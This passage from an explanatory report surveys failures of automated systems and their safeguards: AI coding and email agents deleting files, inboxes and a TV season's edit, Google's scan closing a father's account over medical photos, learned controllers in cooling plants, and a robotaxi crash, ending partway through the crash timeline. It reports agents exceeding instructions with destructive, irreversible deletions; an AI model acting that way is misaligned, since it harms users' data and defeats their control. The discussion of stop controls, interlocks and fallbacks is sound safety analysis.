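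A stop control should work without relying on the model and be available wherever the user gives instructions. OpenClaw's browser dashboard had a Stop button, but Yue was using a chat app on her phone. With a fixed button in the chat, she would not have had to guess which words would stop the agent.

The control also has to be faster than the agent, and people react slowly. Three minutes passed between Yue's question and her last message. If the software had limited the agent to 20 deletions a minute, the agent could have deleted only about 60 emails in that time. Such a limit would hardly affect routine tidying, which doesn't need to be done in seconds.

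### Two later reports: 48,218 files and a television season

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 of his files in 103 seconds. The only evidence is his post, which has since disappeared, so TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes the deletion as alleged.

The mechanism is at least believable. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. One job was to replace an old test folder that contained 614 junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary Windows folder but points to another location, in this case the live files. The clean-up followed the junctions and deleted files there. It removed about 55,550 files, though the developer had wanted to delete only about 7,300 of them.

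Here the agent seems to have remembered its instruction but broken it without detecting that the folders led to the originals. Compaction doesn't explain that error, but the remedy is similar. If the developer had run the job under an account that could read the live files but not change them, the deletion would have failed at the first junction.

A stop control could not have prevented much of the loss, because the agent reportedly deleted about 468 live files a second. A person who noticed the problem and stopped the agent within 15 seconds would still have lost about 7,000 files. In August 2026, another developer, Sebastien Guillemot, interrupted a deletion too late. He had Claude write a script for clearing temporary files, and during a test of its safeguards the clean-up step deleted his home directory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while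 testing deletion safeguards*.

The television case has better evidence of a loss but weaker evidence that an agent caused it. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that a technical breakdown had deleted files and that the backup had also failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that TV4's programme director did not entirely rule out AI involvement.

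These accounts are less contradictory than they seem, since giving an agent permission to delete the only edit would be a human error. But nobody has published the agent's task or a log showing which program deleted the files, so the case is better evidence of the need for backups than of how agents behave.

The raw footage survived, so the producers can cut the season again, though this replaces the lost edit rather than recovering it. The premiere moved from 22 November to some time in 2027, and TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's figure of "several hundred days of work" lost.

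### Why there is often no second copy

Many people mistake a second version in the same place for a backup. The developer on Reddit used Git, which records earlier versions of a project, but he apparently had no copy on another machine. The clean-up destroyed Git's stored contents along with the files, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not recover the files themselves. PocketOS similarly lost access to its backups when its volume was deleted.

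Backups are also hard to keep separate on a personal computer. The owner usually has one account that can access everything, so an agent running under it can too, including any backup drive that is plugged in. A large company may have someone whose job is to store copies elsewhere and test them. At home or in a small team, people usually have to do this alongside their own work, and they only find out that a backup is missing or broken when they need it. Mastiff's failed backup suggests that professional producers can make the same mistake.

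An agent with permission to delete files gives people good reason to reconsider going without a backup, even if that seemed reasonable before. As an invented example, suppose someone has a 1% chance each year of losing their files and would need 100 hours to recreate them. The expected loss is one hour a year, which may be no more than the time it takes to set up a backup and check it. If the agent raises the chance to 5%, the expected loss becomes five hours a year.

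Agents can delete files even during minor tasks. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to find a message that it had accidentally deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He recovered them through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Dropbox presumably still held the deleted files, since a service that only mirrored his folder would have copied the deletion. Guillemot had no daily backup and had to piece most of his data together from Git, session logs and other remnants.

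## A Google account deleted after an automated scan misread a medical photo

Dropbox saved Baude's lecture notes, but a cloud copy is useful only while the provider lets its owner log in. In 2021 Google locked a father in San Francisco out of his account, and later deleted it, because an AI system had flagged photos he took for his son's doctor. Unlike the agents that emptied databases and inboxes, this system did not delete anything by itself. Google's employees reviewed the decision and had more than a year to correct it.

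### From a doctor's request to a closed account

*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Hill, 2022), a New York Times article, describes the case of a father it calls Mark. In February 2021, he noticed that his toddler's genitals were painfully swollen. A nurse asked for photos before a video appointment. Mark took them on his Android phone, his wife sent them in, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. The phone also backed up the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material.

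A Google moderator would then have checked whether the photos met the definition in US federal law. When a moderator confirms a flag, Google locks the account, searches it for more material and sends a report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which can alert the police. Two days after taking the photos, Mark got a notification that Google had disabled his account over "harmful content". He had once worked on a similar moderation tool and assumed a human reviewer would correct the mistake. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google rejected the appeal a few days later without giving a reason.

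Within a week of the photos, the San Francisco police had searched everything in Mark's account under a warrant. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred and tried to tell Mark, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. He did not learn of the investigation until December, when he received a letter. He appealed again with the police report, and Google refused. Around June 2022, the company told him it was permanently deleting the account. He asked a lawyer about suing and decided it was probably not worth the $7,000 it might cost.

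Mark lost more than ten years of emails, contacts and photos, including his record of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile carrier. Without the number or the email address, he could not receive the security codes he needed to log in to other companies' services. A new number with another carrier made up for part of this loss, but nothing could replace the photos. Google's reviewers and the police had also looked through his private files, and reopening the account would not have undone that.

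The same thing happened a day later to a father in Houston who was buying a house. The police cleared him too, but Google kept his account closed.

Google stood by both decisions. Its head of child safety operations told Hill that reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos, but the child's symptom was swelling. She also said reviewers had found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it sounded like a family morning he might have filmed. Google's refusal was therefore based on more than the medical photos, although the police had access to the whole account and found no abuse in it.

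Neither father recovered his account, according to an update from Hill in the blog post *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*. One of them did retrieve some of his data from the copy that Google had given the police under a search warrant.

### Matching known images and classifying new ones

Google looks for abuse material in two ways. One is hash matching, which computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each image and compares it with those of images that people have already confirmed as abuse. Tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA can match even slightly altered images. In the post *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, Jasper (2022), the Google vice-president responsible for this work, writes that about 90% of the imagery Google reports matches known material.

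Hash matching can't find newly made images because no database contains them yet, so it would hardly ever flag a photo that a parent has just taken. In 2018 Google developed a classifier for new images, which estimates how closely they resemble confirmed abuse images. Google also trained it on innocent pictures, such as photos of children in the bath, to teach it not to flag them.

That training doesn't help much with a close-up of a child's genitals, which may look the same whether a parent took it for a doctor or an abuser took it. The difference is who took it and why, and such things are "invisible in a photo", as the law professor Kate Klonick told Hill. The moderator had the same incomplete evidence as the scan, which is probably why the human check failed here.

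Hash matching also makes mistakes. The digital rights group EFF cites 75 LinkedIn accounts that were reported to European authorities in late 2021 because of matches. Manual review confirmed only 31 of them. A match can also be correct even though the account owner is innocent. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Google locked Mark Russo out of his account for months after he uploaded a widely used research dataset to Google Drive. The dataset did contain abuse images, but he hadn't known, so better image recognition would not have helped him.

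An error by the classifier can also spread to hash matching, because NCMEC adds confirmed images to a database it shares with technology companies. If a photo were wrongly confirmed and added, another company's match might look like independent evidence while only repeating the first mistake. Mark's wife deleted the photos from her iPhone in case Apple flagged her next. Google says it checks every hash itself before using it, which reduces the risk of repeating an error but again depends on people judging from the image alone.

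### Why an accurate classifier flags many innocent photos

Suppose people upload a billion photos, and three in every million show abuse. Then 3,000 of the photos show abuse and 999,997,000 are innocent. The figures in this example are illustrative, but Microsoft identified about 2.7 items per million as abuse material in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025). That rate counts only what Microsoft found.

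A classifier that catches 90% of the abusive photos flags 2,700 of them. Even if it is right about 99.999% of the innocent photos, it wrongly flags about 10,000 of them, so only 21% of its flags are correct.

| Innocent photos that the classifier flags | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 2,700 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,700 | 21% |
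| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,700 | 73% |

More generally, let b be the share of photos that are abusive (the base rate), s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of innocent photos that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is

b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

When b is very small, most flags are wrong unless f is even smaller. In the middle row, the classifier rarely flags an innocent photo, but it still flags more innocent photos than there are photos of abuse.

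Human review removes most of the wrong flags. If moderators wrongly confirm 1% of the 10,000 wrong flags, 100 innocent people lose their accounts, assuming one photo each. But moderators probably make more mistakes on some kinds of photos than others. If 400 of the flagged photos are medical and moderators confirm half of those, 200 parents lose their accounts even if the moderators make no other mistakes.

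Published accuracy figures are hard to interpret because they use different denominators. A European commissioner claimed that detection is "significantly above 90%" accurate, and EFF objects that scanning billions of messages would then produce millions of false flags. That conclusion follows if the technology wrongly flags several percent of innocent messages, but not if the claim means that over 90% of flags are correct, which would be impressive.

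The European Commission's report gives Google's 2024 error rate for hash matching in email and messaging in the EU as 0.54%, or 10 wrong flags out of 1,834. Yubo, a social app, reported an error rate of 13% for its detection of new abuse material and grooming. Google counts a flag as an error only when its own reviewers reject it. By that method, the flag on Mark's photos would have counted as correct, because the reviewers agreed with the classifier.

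### The case for scanning

The scanning does find children who are being abused. Google's *What is CSAM?* describes a report about a single known image that led police to someone who was abusing children in their care, and three children were rescued. Another report, which included classroom images Google had not seen before, led to the identification of two children. Google chose these examples, but it also makes many reports, about 53,000 to NCMEC in 30 days according to *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026). Automated detection accounted for 99.57% of the content Google reported in the second half of 2025, so most of those reports would probably not exist without scanning.

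Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, wants companies to look for new abuse material more widely. Its *Periodic notice Report 2* criticises Google for not doing so in Gmail or Google Chat in the first half of 2025. On Google Drive, Google used such tools only for accounts it had already flagged as suspicious. If one photo in 1,000 in those accounts is abusive, the classifier from the middle row of the table is right in about 99% of its flags instead of 21%. But scanning only those accounts misses every abuser whose account has raised no suspicion.

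US law also requires Google to report any abuse material it finds, and Google can't legally return it. Dave Willner, who has worked on safety at several technology companies, told the Times in an article republished by the NZ Herald that even innocent family photos can be dangerous, because paedophiles collect and share them. These are good reasons to report and remove a photo, but much weaker reasons to cut off a phone number or delete ten years of email, which Google did under its own policy.

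### Suspension, export and appeal

Google suspended Mark's account before deleting it. About 16 months passed between the closure and the deletion notice, and he had the police report for roughly the last six. An hour's delay would have been enough for Crane, because he could have cancelled the deletion himself. Mark needed Google's agreement, so even a much longer delay didn't help him.

Google could reverse such closures when it chose to. In 2022 it restored the account of a mother in Colorado whose nine-year-old had uploaded a video of himself dancing naked. This took four months and an inquiry from the Times, according to excerpts in the blog post *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023). Under the schedule Google had described, it should have deleted her data by then.

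Google could also have suspended only part of the account, blocking uploads and sharing while letting Mark receive email, phone calls and login codes. The investigator could then have reached him. An abuser might exploit the remaining access, though receiving messages is less dangerous than sending them. Google now says it may show a warning, restrict certain products or disable the whole account, depending on severity.

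Exporting data is harder to get right. According to Google's *Your account is disabled*, locked-out users can sometimes download their data, but Google may refuse in cases of child sexual abuse. Refusing a full download makes sense, since the archive might contain abuse images that the scan missed. Calendar entries and tax documents carry far less risk. Contacts could help an abuser reach a victim, so Google could withhold them until the police close the case. Jason Scott, a digital archivist, wants a legal duty to return people's data even after a violation. That seems too broad for images but reasonable for most of what Mark lost.

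An appeal in which Google took the police report seriously would have helped him most. Two months after Hill's article, Jasper promised more detailed reasons for suspensions and an appeals process that would accept documents from independent professionals and the police. In 2023 Google did tell Jennifer Watkins, an Australian mother, that it had closed her account over child exploitation. Her seven-year-old son had filmed his bottom for a dare. She explained this in repeated appeals, but Google rejected them. Its agents said that even a child's unwitting act broke the rules. A day after a Times reporter asked about the case, Google restored the account and said it understood that the upload was not malicious.

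Watkins had already given Google that explanation. Her appeals seem to have failed because the reviewers were deciding whether the video broke a rule, which it did, not whether she deserved to lose her account. Additional evidence can help only if reviewers are allowed to act on it.

Google now reviews at most two appeals in child abuse cases and closes any further ones without review. Mark received his police report about ten months after the closure, so someone who had used both appeals in the first few weeks would have had none left when the report arrived. Google could reopen a case whenever the owner produces a new document from the police or a doctor. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide for moderation professionals, warns that making appeals very easy attracts many that have little chance of success, but few people could produce a letter from the police to support one.

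The number of appeals also seems manageable, at least in Europe. According to the European Commission, Google received 216 appeals in 2024 over suspensions linked to email and messaging in the EU, and reinstated 19 accounts. The number of innocent owners among the other 197 is unknown, because Google reviewed its own decisions and none of them went to court.

### Meta's bans and the EU's rules

People banned from Facebook and Instagram describe similar problems. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, published its first ruling on a disabled account, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*. The Board agreed with Meta's permanent ban on someone who had threatened a journalist, but criticised how Meta disables accounts in general. It drew on more than 750 public comments, according to the digital rights group SMEX. In the Board's summary of the comments,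 quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, many people said they could not appeal, had received no explanation or could not download their content, and many believed that no human had been involved. The commenters chose to write in, so their complaints don't show how often Meta bans the wrong person.

*Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (2026) reports that the Board wants Meta to tell users which rule they broke, what the penalty is, how to appeal and what role AI played. The Board also wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing when they appeal. Mark was able to do this in 2021, but his appeal still failed.

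The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for online platforms, meaning services that spread users' content to the public. Article 20 gives users at least six months to challenge a removal or suspension, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the challenge. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 3,488 appeals from users under this article in the second half of 2025, or 42% of those it received, according to its *Appeals by Reporters*. Those appeals cover every kind of moderation, so the figure isn't comparable with Google's 19 out of 216, but it shows that appeals can overturn many decisions.

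A private photo backup probably falls outside Article 20, because it doesn't publish anything. Email and private messages generally also fall outside it, though a temporary EU law from 2021 required companies that scanned them for abuse to offer a complaints procedure and correct errors without delay. A parent in Europe would therefore have a clearer right of appeal over a public YouTube video than over a photo meant only for the family and the doctor.

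## Industrial equipment: AI control of cooling plants

An AI feature that runs machinery may change the machinery's settings every few minutes, and a mistake may burst a pipe before anybody notices it. Google's reviewers, by comparison, had more than a year to reopen Mark's account. The engineers who put AI in charge of cooling plants relied mainly on limits that the model could not change and on a way to return to ordinary control.

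### How a learned controller runs a plant

Large buildings and data centres often cool their air with cold water. Chillers cool the water, pumps circulate it, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. An ordinary control system runs this equipment by fixed rules, largely through setpoints, which are target values for each machine, such as a water temperature. The most efficient combination of setpoints changes with the weather and the amount of heat to be removed, and fixed rules follow these changes only roughly.

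In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, built a system that recommended settings to data-centre operators. It cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But the operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the developers let the system change the settings itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

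1. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system discards combinations that would break the operators' safety limits, and those it has little confidence in.
4. It sends the data centre the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use.
5. The data centre's own control system checks the settings against a second set of limits before applying them.

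Steps 1 to 4 run in the cloud and step 5 runs on site, so the local limits still hold if the cloud software goes wrong. But the two checks are only partly independent, because both may pass a bad setting if they rely on the same faulty thermometer.

If the AI system breaks a safety limit, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid a jolt to the equipment. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time, and the old rules, which Google kept in place, then take over.

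Gamble and Gao report that efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when autonomous control began and about 30% better nine months later. Because the comparison is with earlier performance, other changes at the data centres could account for part of the improvement. Google kept the system within a narrower range of settings than it might have, giving up some savings for safety.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

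*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a similar controller with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the results of actions, in this case the energy that the plant used. The two test sites were a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

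Every five minutes, the controller considered up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 measured conditions, such as water temperature. The controller treated disagreement among the networks as uncertainty. If μ is the average prediction for a condition, σ is the standard deviation of the ten predictions and u is the upper limit, a combination stayed in the running only if

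μ + σ ≤ u

For example, suppose the limit is 45°F (about 7°C) and the average prediction is 44.2°F. The combination passes if σ is 0.5°F, because the total is 44.7°F, but fails if σ is 1.0°F, because the total is then 45.2°F.

The controller usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after applying a similar penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases, it instead tried a promising but uncertain combination to learn from the result. At 288 decisions a day, that is about 14 experiments a day on a working plant, although each had to pass the filter first.

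There were also 59 limits on the settings themselves. The software could guarantee these by refusing to send a forbidden setting. It could not guarantee the 24 limits on measured conditions, because meeting them depended on accurate predictions. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution and σ measures them accurately, a combination that only just passes the filter still breaks the limit about 16% of the time. The team accepted small violations of these limits, which is reasonable if a shop gets slightly warm but would not be if the violation could injure someone.

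The learned controller and the ordinary rules ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The team left out the first two hours after each handover and compared hours that had similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the 9% site as the university and the 13% site as the commercial building.

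This is a stronger design than Google's comparison with past performance. The ordinary rules had also been improved before the trials, so the savings over a typical plant might be larger. But both trials took place between seasons, and the controller saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high, because a plant running near full capacity leaves little to optimise.

An ordinary accuracy score would have missed some of the difficulties. The old rules had rarely varied certain settings, so a network could ignore those settings and still predict the plant's energy use well from the historical data. Such a network would be useless for choosing those settings. The team therefore wrote tests based on engineers' knowledge, such as checking whether the predicted energy use rose when too many chillers ran at low demand.

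Sensor errors caused another problem. In one example, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, so the controller learned to request 47°F to get water at the permitted 45°F. This saved energy but made the controller dependent on the error. If a technician had corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same request would have produced water 2°F too warm until the model adapted.

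Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted combination. Control then returned automatically to the ordinary rules, as it did when the controller exceeded a limit by more than a tolerable amount. Someone at Trane had to flip a switch by hand before the AI could resume.

Luo and colleagues don't report any accidents, but the trials were too short to reveal much about rare ones. The AI was in control on alternate days during two three-month trials, for a total of roughly 90 days. Even if no accidents happened in that time, the true rate could be as high as one a month, at the 95% confidence level.

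### What runs in plants in 2025 and 2026

These systems are several years old, and there is little recent evidence about their use. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes Google's system in the present tense but repeats savings figures from 2016. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (March 2026) treats the building trials as two field experiments, not as a lasting rollout.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI across operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. According to the guidance, plants typically use predictive machine-learning models close to the equipment, for instance to spot early signs of a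 fault or estimate when a machine will need maintenance. Some modern controllers run small models that balance loads or help keep a process in a known safe state.

Companies typically use large language models further away, in the business network, where the models may analyse data exported from the plant. The guidance lists potential uses alongside established ones, so it doesn't show how many plants use either kind of model or whether any have gone further. The guidance also warns that suppliers are building AI into their devices, some of which may need an internet connection to work. A plant could therefore gain an AI feature when it replaces a controller. CISA advises owners to ask suppliers for details of such features and a way to turn them off.

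### Why a plant has no undo button

The sensor readings in Google's system resemble a database snapshot, but nobody can use them to return a plant to an earlier state. They may show that a pipe was intact five minutes before it burst, but they can't undo the damage. The owner can compensate for it by replacing the pipe and drying out the building, but a worker's injury may be permanent.

Many mistakes in a cooling plant are easy to correct. If a controller makes the water slightly too warm, an operator can lower the setpoint and the building will cool down again. The wasted energy can't be recovered, but it costs little.

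Delay makes other mistakes harder to correct. In the commercial trials, a chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours, because frequent switching is bad for the equipment. Before turning one off, the controller had to predict whether the others could cool the building for the next two hours. If the prediction was wrong, it could not turn the chiller back on straight away. The model only predicted 15 minutes ahead, so the team wrote rules to decide how many chillers to run instead.

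A delay can also mislead the person watching. If a room takes 20 minutes to warm up after a cooling failure, the temperature looks normal for the first few minutes, when intervention would do the most good. Soft delete gives people time because nothing permanent happens during the waiting period, whereas damage may already be developing in a plant.

Stopping everything can also cause harm. Stopping an agent halfway through deleting files spares the remaining files, but when a cooling plant stops, the servers keep producing heat. Stopping a pump may also leave water standing in a pipe that is about to freeze. In 2023, a Cruise driverless car injured someone during a manoeuvre meant to bring it to a safe stop. Designers therefore need to choose a safe state for each hazard, which for a cooling plant usually means continuing to cool under simpler rules.

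### A temperature interlock, step by step

Water that freezes inside a chiller can split the chiller's tubes. To prevent this, a designer can fit an interlock with its own thermometer and a relay that cuts power to the compressor, the part that drives the cooling. In the example below, the range of permitted setpoints comes from Luo and colleagues, and the other figures are illustrative.

The controller may set the target water temperature between 40°F and 52°F (about 4°C to 11°C). If the model outputs a target of 30°F, the software rejects it and the interlock does not need to act. A permitted target can be more dangerous if the chiller's ordinary thermometer is wrong. If the target is 40°F and the thermometer reads 9°F too high, the chiller will keep cooling until the real temperature approaches 31°F, which is below the freezing point of 32°F.

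To find the temperature at which the interlock should act, the designer adds up what could go wrong after that moment. If the water cools by 0.5°F a minute and the compressor takes two minutes to stop, the water loses another 1°F. The interlock's thermometer may be wrong by 1°F, and the designer wants 2°F to spare. The interlock should therefore cut the power at

32 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 36°F

In the worst case, the water is at 35°F when the thermometer reads 36°F, and it falls to 34°F before the compressor stops, so it doesn't freeze. The relay never receives the model's request, so no output from the model can change this result. The interlock would work equally well if a technician had typed in the wrong number.

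| What goes wrong | Software limit on requests | Low-temperature interlock |
|---|---|---|
| The model requests 30°F | Refuses the request | Not needed |
| The model requests 40°F and the ordinary thermometer reads 9°F too high | Allows the request | Cuts power at 36°F |
| The model requests 52°F on a hot day and the servers overheat | Allows the request | Does nothing |

The hazard in the last row is different and needs its own protection, such as a high-temperature switch that starts another chiller. An interlock protects only against dangers that somebody foresaw and a sensor can detect. Hulten's limit on wood pellets follows the same principle but runs as software in the product.

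The plant must also keep providing cooling after the interlock stops the first chiller. In this example, the pumps should keep running and the ordinary controls should start a second chiller. Cutting power to the whole plant would protect the tubes but might ruin the servers. Somebody should inspect the first chiller before it restarts, because automatic restarts could repeatedly bring it close to freezing.

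### A death at a sorting plant in South Korea

At about 7:45 pm on 7 November 2023, an industrial robot's arm crushed a man in his forties against a conveyor belt at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a robotics company and had come to check the robot's sensor. He died of head and chest injuries.

In early coverage, the Korea Times (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that the robot had apparently identified the man as a box. The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* presented this as fact.

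The police soon gave a different account. The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), an Associated Press report, quotes Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the local police station, as saying that the machine "wasn't an advanced, artificial intelligence-powered robot". It simply picked up boxes and put them on pallets. Another police official, who was not authorised to speak publicly, said that security video showed the man near the robot with a box in his hands. The robot's sensors detect boxes, so the one he was holding had probably triggered the arm. The official said it was "clearly not" a case of a robot confusing a human with a box.

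If that account is right, the sensor may have worked as designed, because a box was within reach. A more accurate sensor would have detected the box too. The useful change would have been a separate safeguard that stopped the arm when a person came near, whatever the box sensor detected.

It is unclear from the reports whether the robot had a fence or an interlock, and why it could move with full force during an inspection. The police thought human error was more likely than a fault in the machine, but they were still investigating possible defects and poor design. Human error would be an incomplete explanation, because anyone who checks a sensor has to go near it. The case is evidence of the dangers of automated machinery, but based on what the police said, it should not count as a death caused by AI.

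An interlock also has to remain in use. In 2017 a robotic arm crushed and killed Andrew Tibbott, a worker at a garden supplies company in West Yorkshire, after he tried to clean a sensor on an automated bagging line. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Company owner jailed and firm fined £700,000 after death of employee*, the line had safety fencing and a system that cut the power if anyone stepped inside. People had deliberately disabled or bypassed these protections within weeks of the line's installation in early 2015, and they were still not working when Tibbott died.

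Workers can also isolate a machine, which means cutting off its power so it can't restart while somebody is near it. In January 2025, an industrial arm at a food packaging manufacturer in Queensland reactivated, knocked a worker over and broke three ribs. The state's Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor reports that a court sentenced the company in July 2026, and that its failings included not isolating the arm. Isolation doesn't suit every job, because some sensors have to be tested with the power on. For those jobs, a robot can run in a slow mode in which it stops as soon as the worker releases a switch.

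### What the agencies advise on safety decisions

CISA and its partners write that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They are concerned that the models aren't reliable enough and may produce plausible but false information. False information remains a risk even if a model has no access to the controls, because an operator who acts on it may create unsafe conditions or damage equipment.

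For other AI, the agencies advise limiting active control without a person involved in the decision. They warn that problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". Approving every change would be impractical at the pace of the building trials, where the AI made 288 decisions a day with 12 settings each, or 3,456 values. Google's operators had already found a recommendation system too laborious. A more workable suggestion in the guidance, for AI that updates control logic, is to bring in a person when the system crosses a safety threshold or another sensor gives a conflicting reading.

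It also calls for fallback to ordinary automation or manual operation, with thresholds set in advance. Google and Trane had both built versions of this years earlier. But manual fallback depends on people who still know how to run the plant, and the agencies warn that operators may lose this skill if they rely on AI. A plant that never practises manual control may therefore be unable to fall back on it.

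False alarms are also a problem because they can stop equipment unnecessarily and distract operators, who may then make mistakes. Even a model that only monitors the plant can contribute to an accident this way.

The document's guidance is not legally binding. The agencies say that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to a hazard.

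### Safety standards and the EU Machinery Regulation

Functional-safety standards set targets for how often a protective function may fail. IEC 61508, the general international standard, has four levels. At the second level, a function that has to act no more than once a year may fail between once in 1,000 and once in 100 times it is needed.

If a chiller would freeze once every five years without an interlock, and the interlock fails once in 200 times, adding the interlock reduces freezing to about once in 1,000 years. As with PocketOS's backups, multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent, which they would not be if the interlock used the chiller's ordinary thermometer. Under IEC 61511, a related standard for process plants, the protective system should therefore generally be separate from the ordinary controls.

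A learned model has difficulty meeting such targets because its errors may cluster in untested situations. CISA notes that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that most international technical standards for AI were written for office and business computing. The simplest solution is often to let the model optimise the plant and use a conventional device to protect it.

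This division will soon matter more in EU law. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, says there is no transition period. Under the new rules, an independent body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function, and any machinery with such a system built in. A machine that continues to learn must also stay within defined limits.

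The controller in the building trials retrained every day, so its behaviour clearly evolved. But it was designed to save energy, and other equipment performed the safety functions, so its evolving behaviour alone would probably not make this assessment necessary. If a manufacturer replaced the freeze interlock with a learned model that kept adapting, the assessment would probably be needed. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that stops learning before the machine goes on sale.

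The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of duties for machinery, but lawmakers changed this in 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that machinery is now exempt from the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, so in principle a manufacturer won't need a separate assessment under that law. The European Commission can add AI-specific requirements to the machinery rules later.

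| EU rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | In force until the Machinery Regulation replaces it |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, including some in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for AI safety components in products under other EU safety laws, with machinery exempt | 2 August 2028 |

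Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), which describes the provisional agreement reached in May, adds that AI which only assists users or optimises performance does not automatically count as high-risk, provided its failure would not endanger health or safety. An energy-saving controller has a good claim to that exception if it operates behind a working interlock, but may not qualify without one.

The Social Europe opinion piece *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the exemption for machinery because AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards. The concern is reasonable, but the exemption leaves a smaller gap than it might seem to, because the Machinery Regulation's provisions on self-evolving safety functions will apply from January 2027. The main uncertainty is over learned safety functions that don't continue to evolve.

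## A driverless car that moved after a crash: Cruise, 2023

A cooling plant whose AI breaks a limit can usually fall back on simpler rules and keep cooling, but a driverless car has no fallback that is as reliably safe. If it stops in the road, other traffic may hit it, but to pull over it has to move again, possibly with someone in the way. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

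Most of the evidence comes from Cruise's (2024) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. It contains a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent and an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into what Cruise told the authorities. Cruise hired both firms. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, which blacked out much of the description of its collision software before publication. Smith (2024) points out that GM was also a client of Quinn Emanuel, and that the firm's report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used the same documents and judged the car's design more harshly.

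### The crash, second by second

At about 9:29 pm the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan on its left were waiting at a red light. When the light turned green, both set off across the junction. On the far side, a pedestrian was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

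The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | What happened | Cruise car's speed | What its software inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the pedestrian | 17.6 mph | Neither she nor the Nissan would enter its path |
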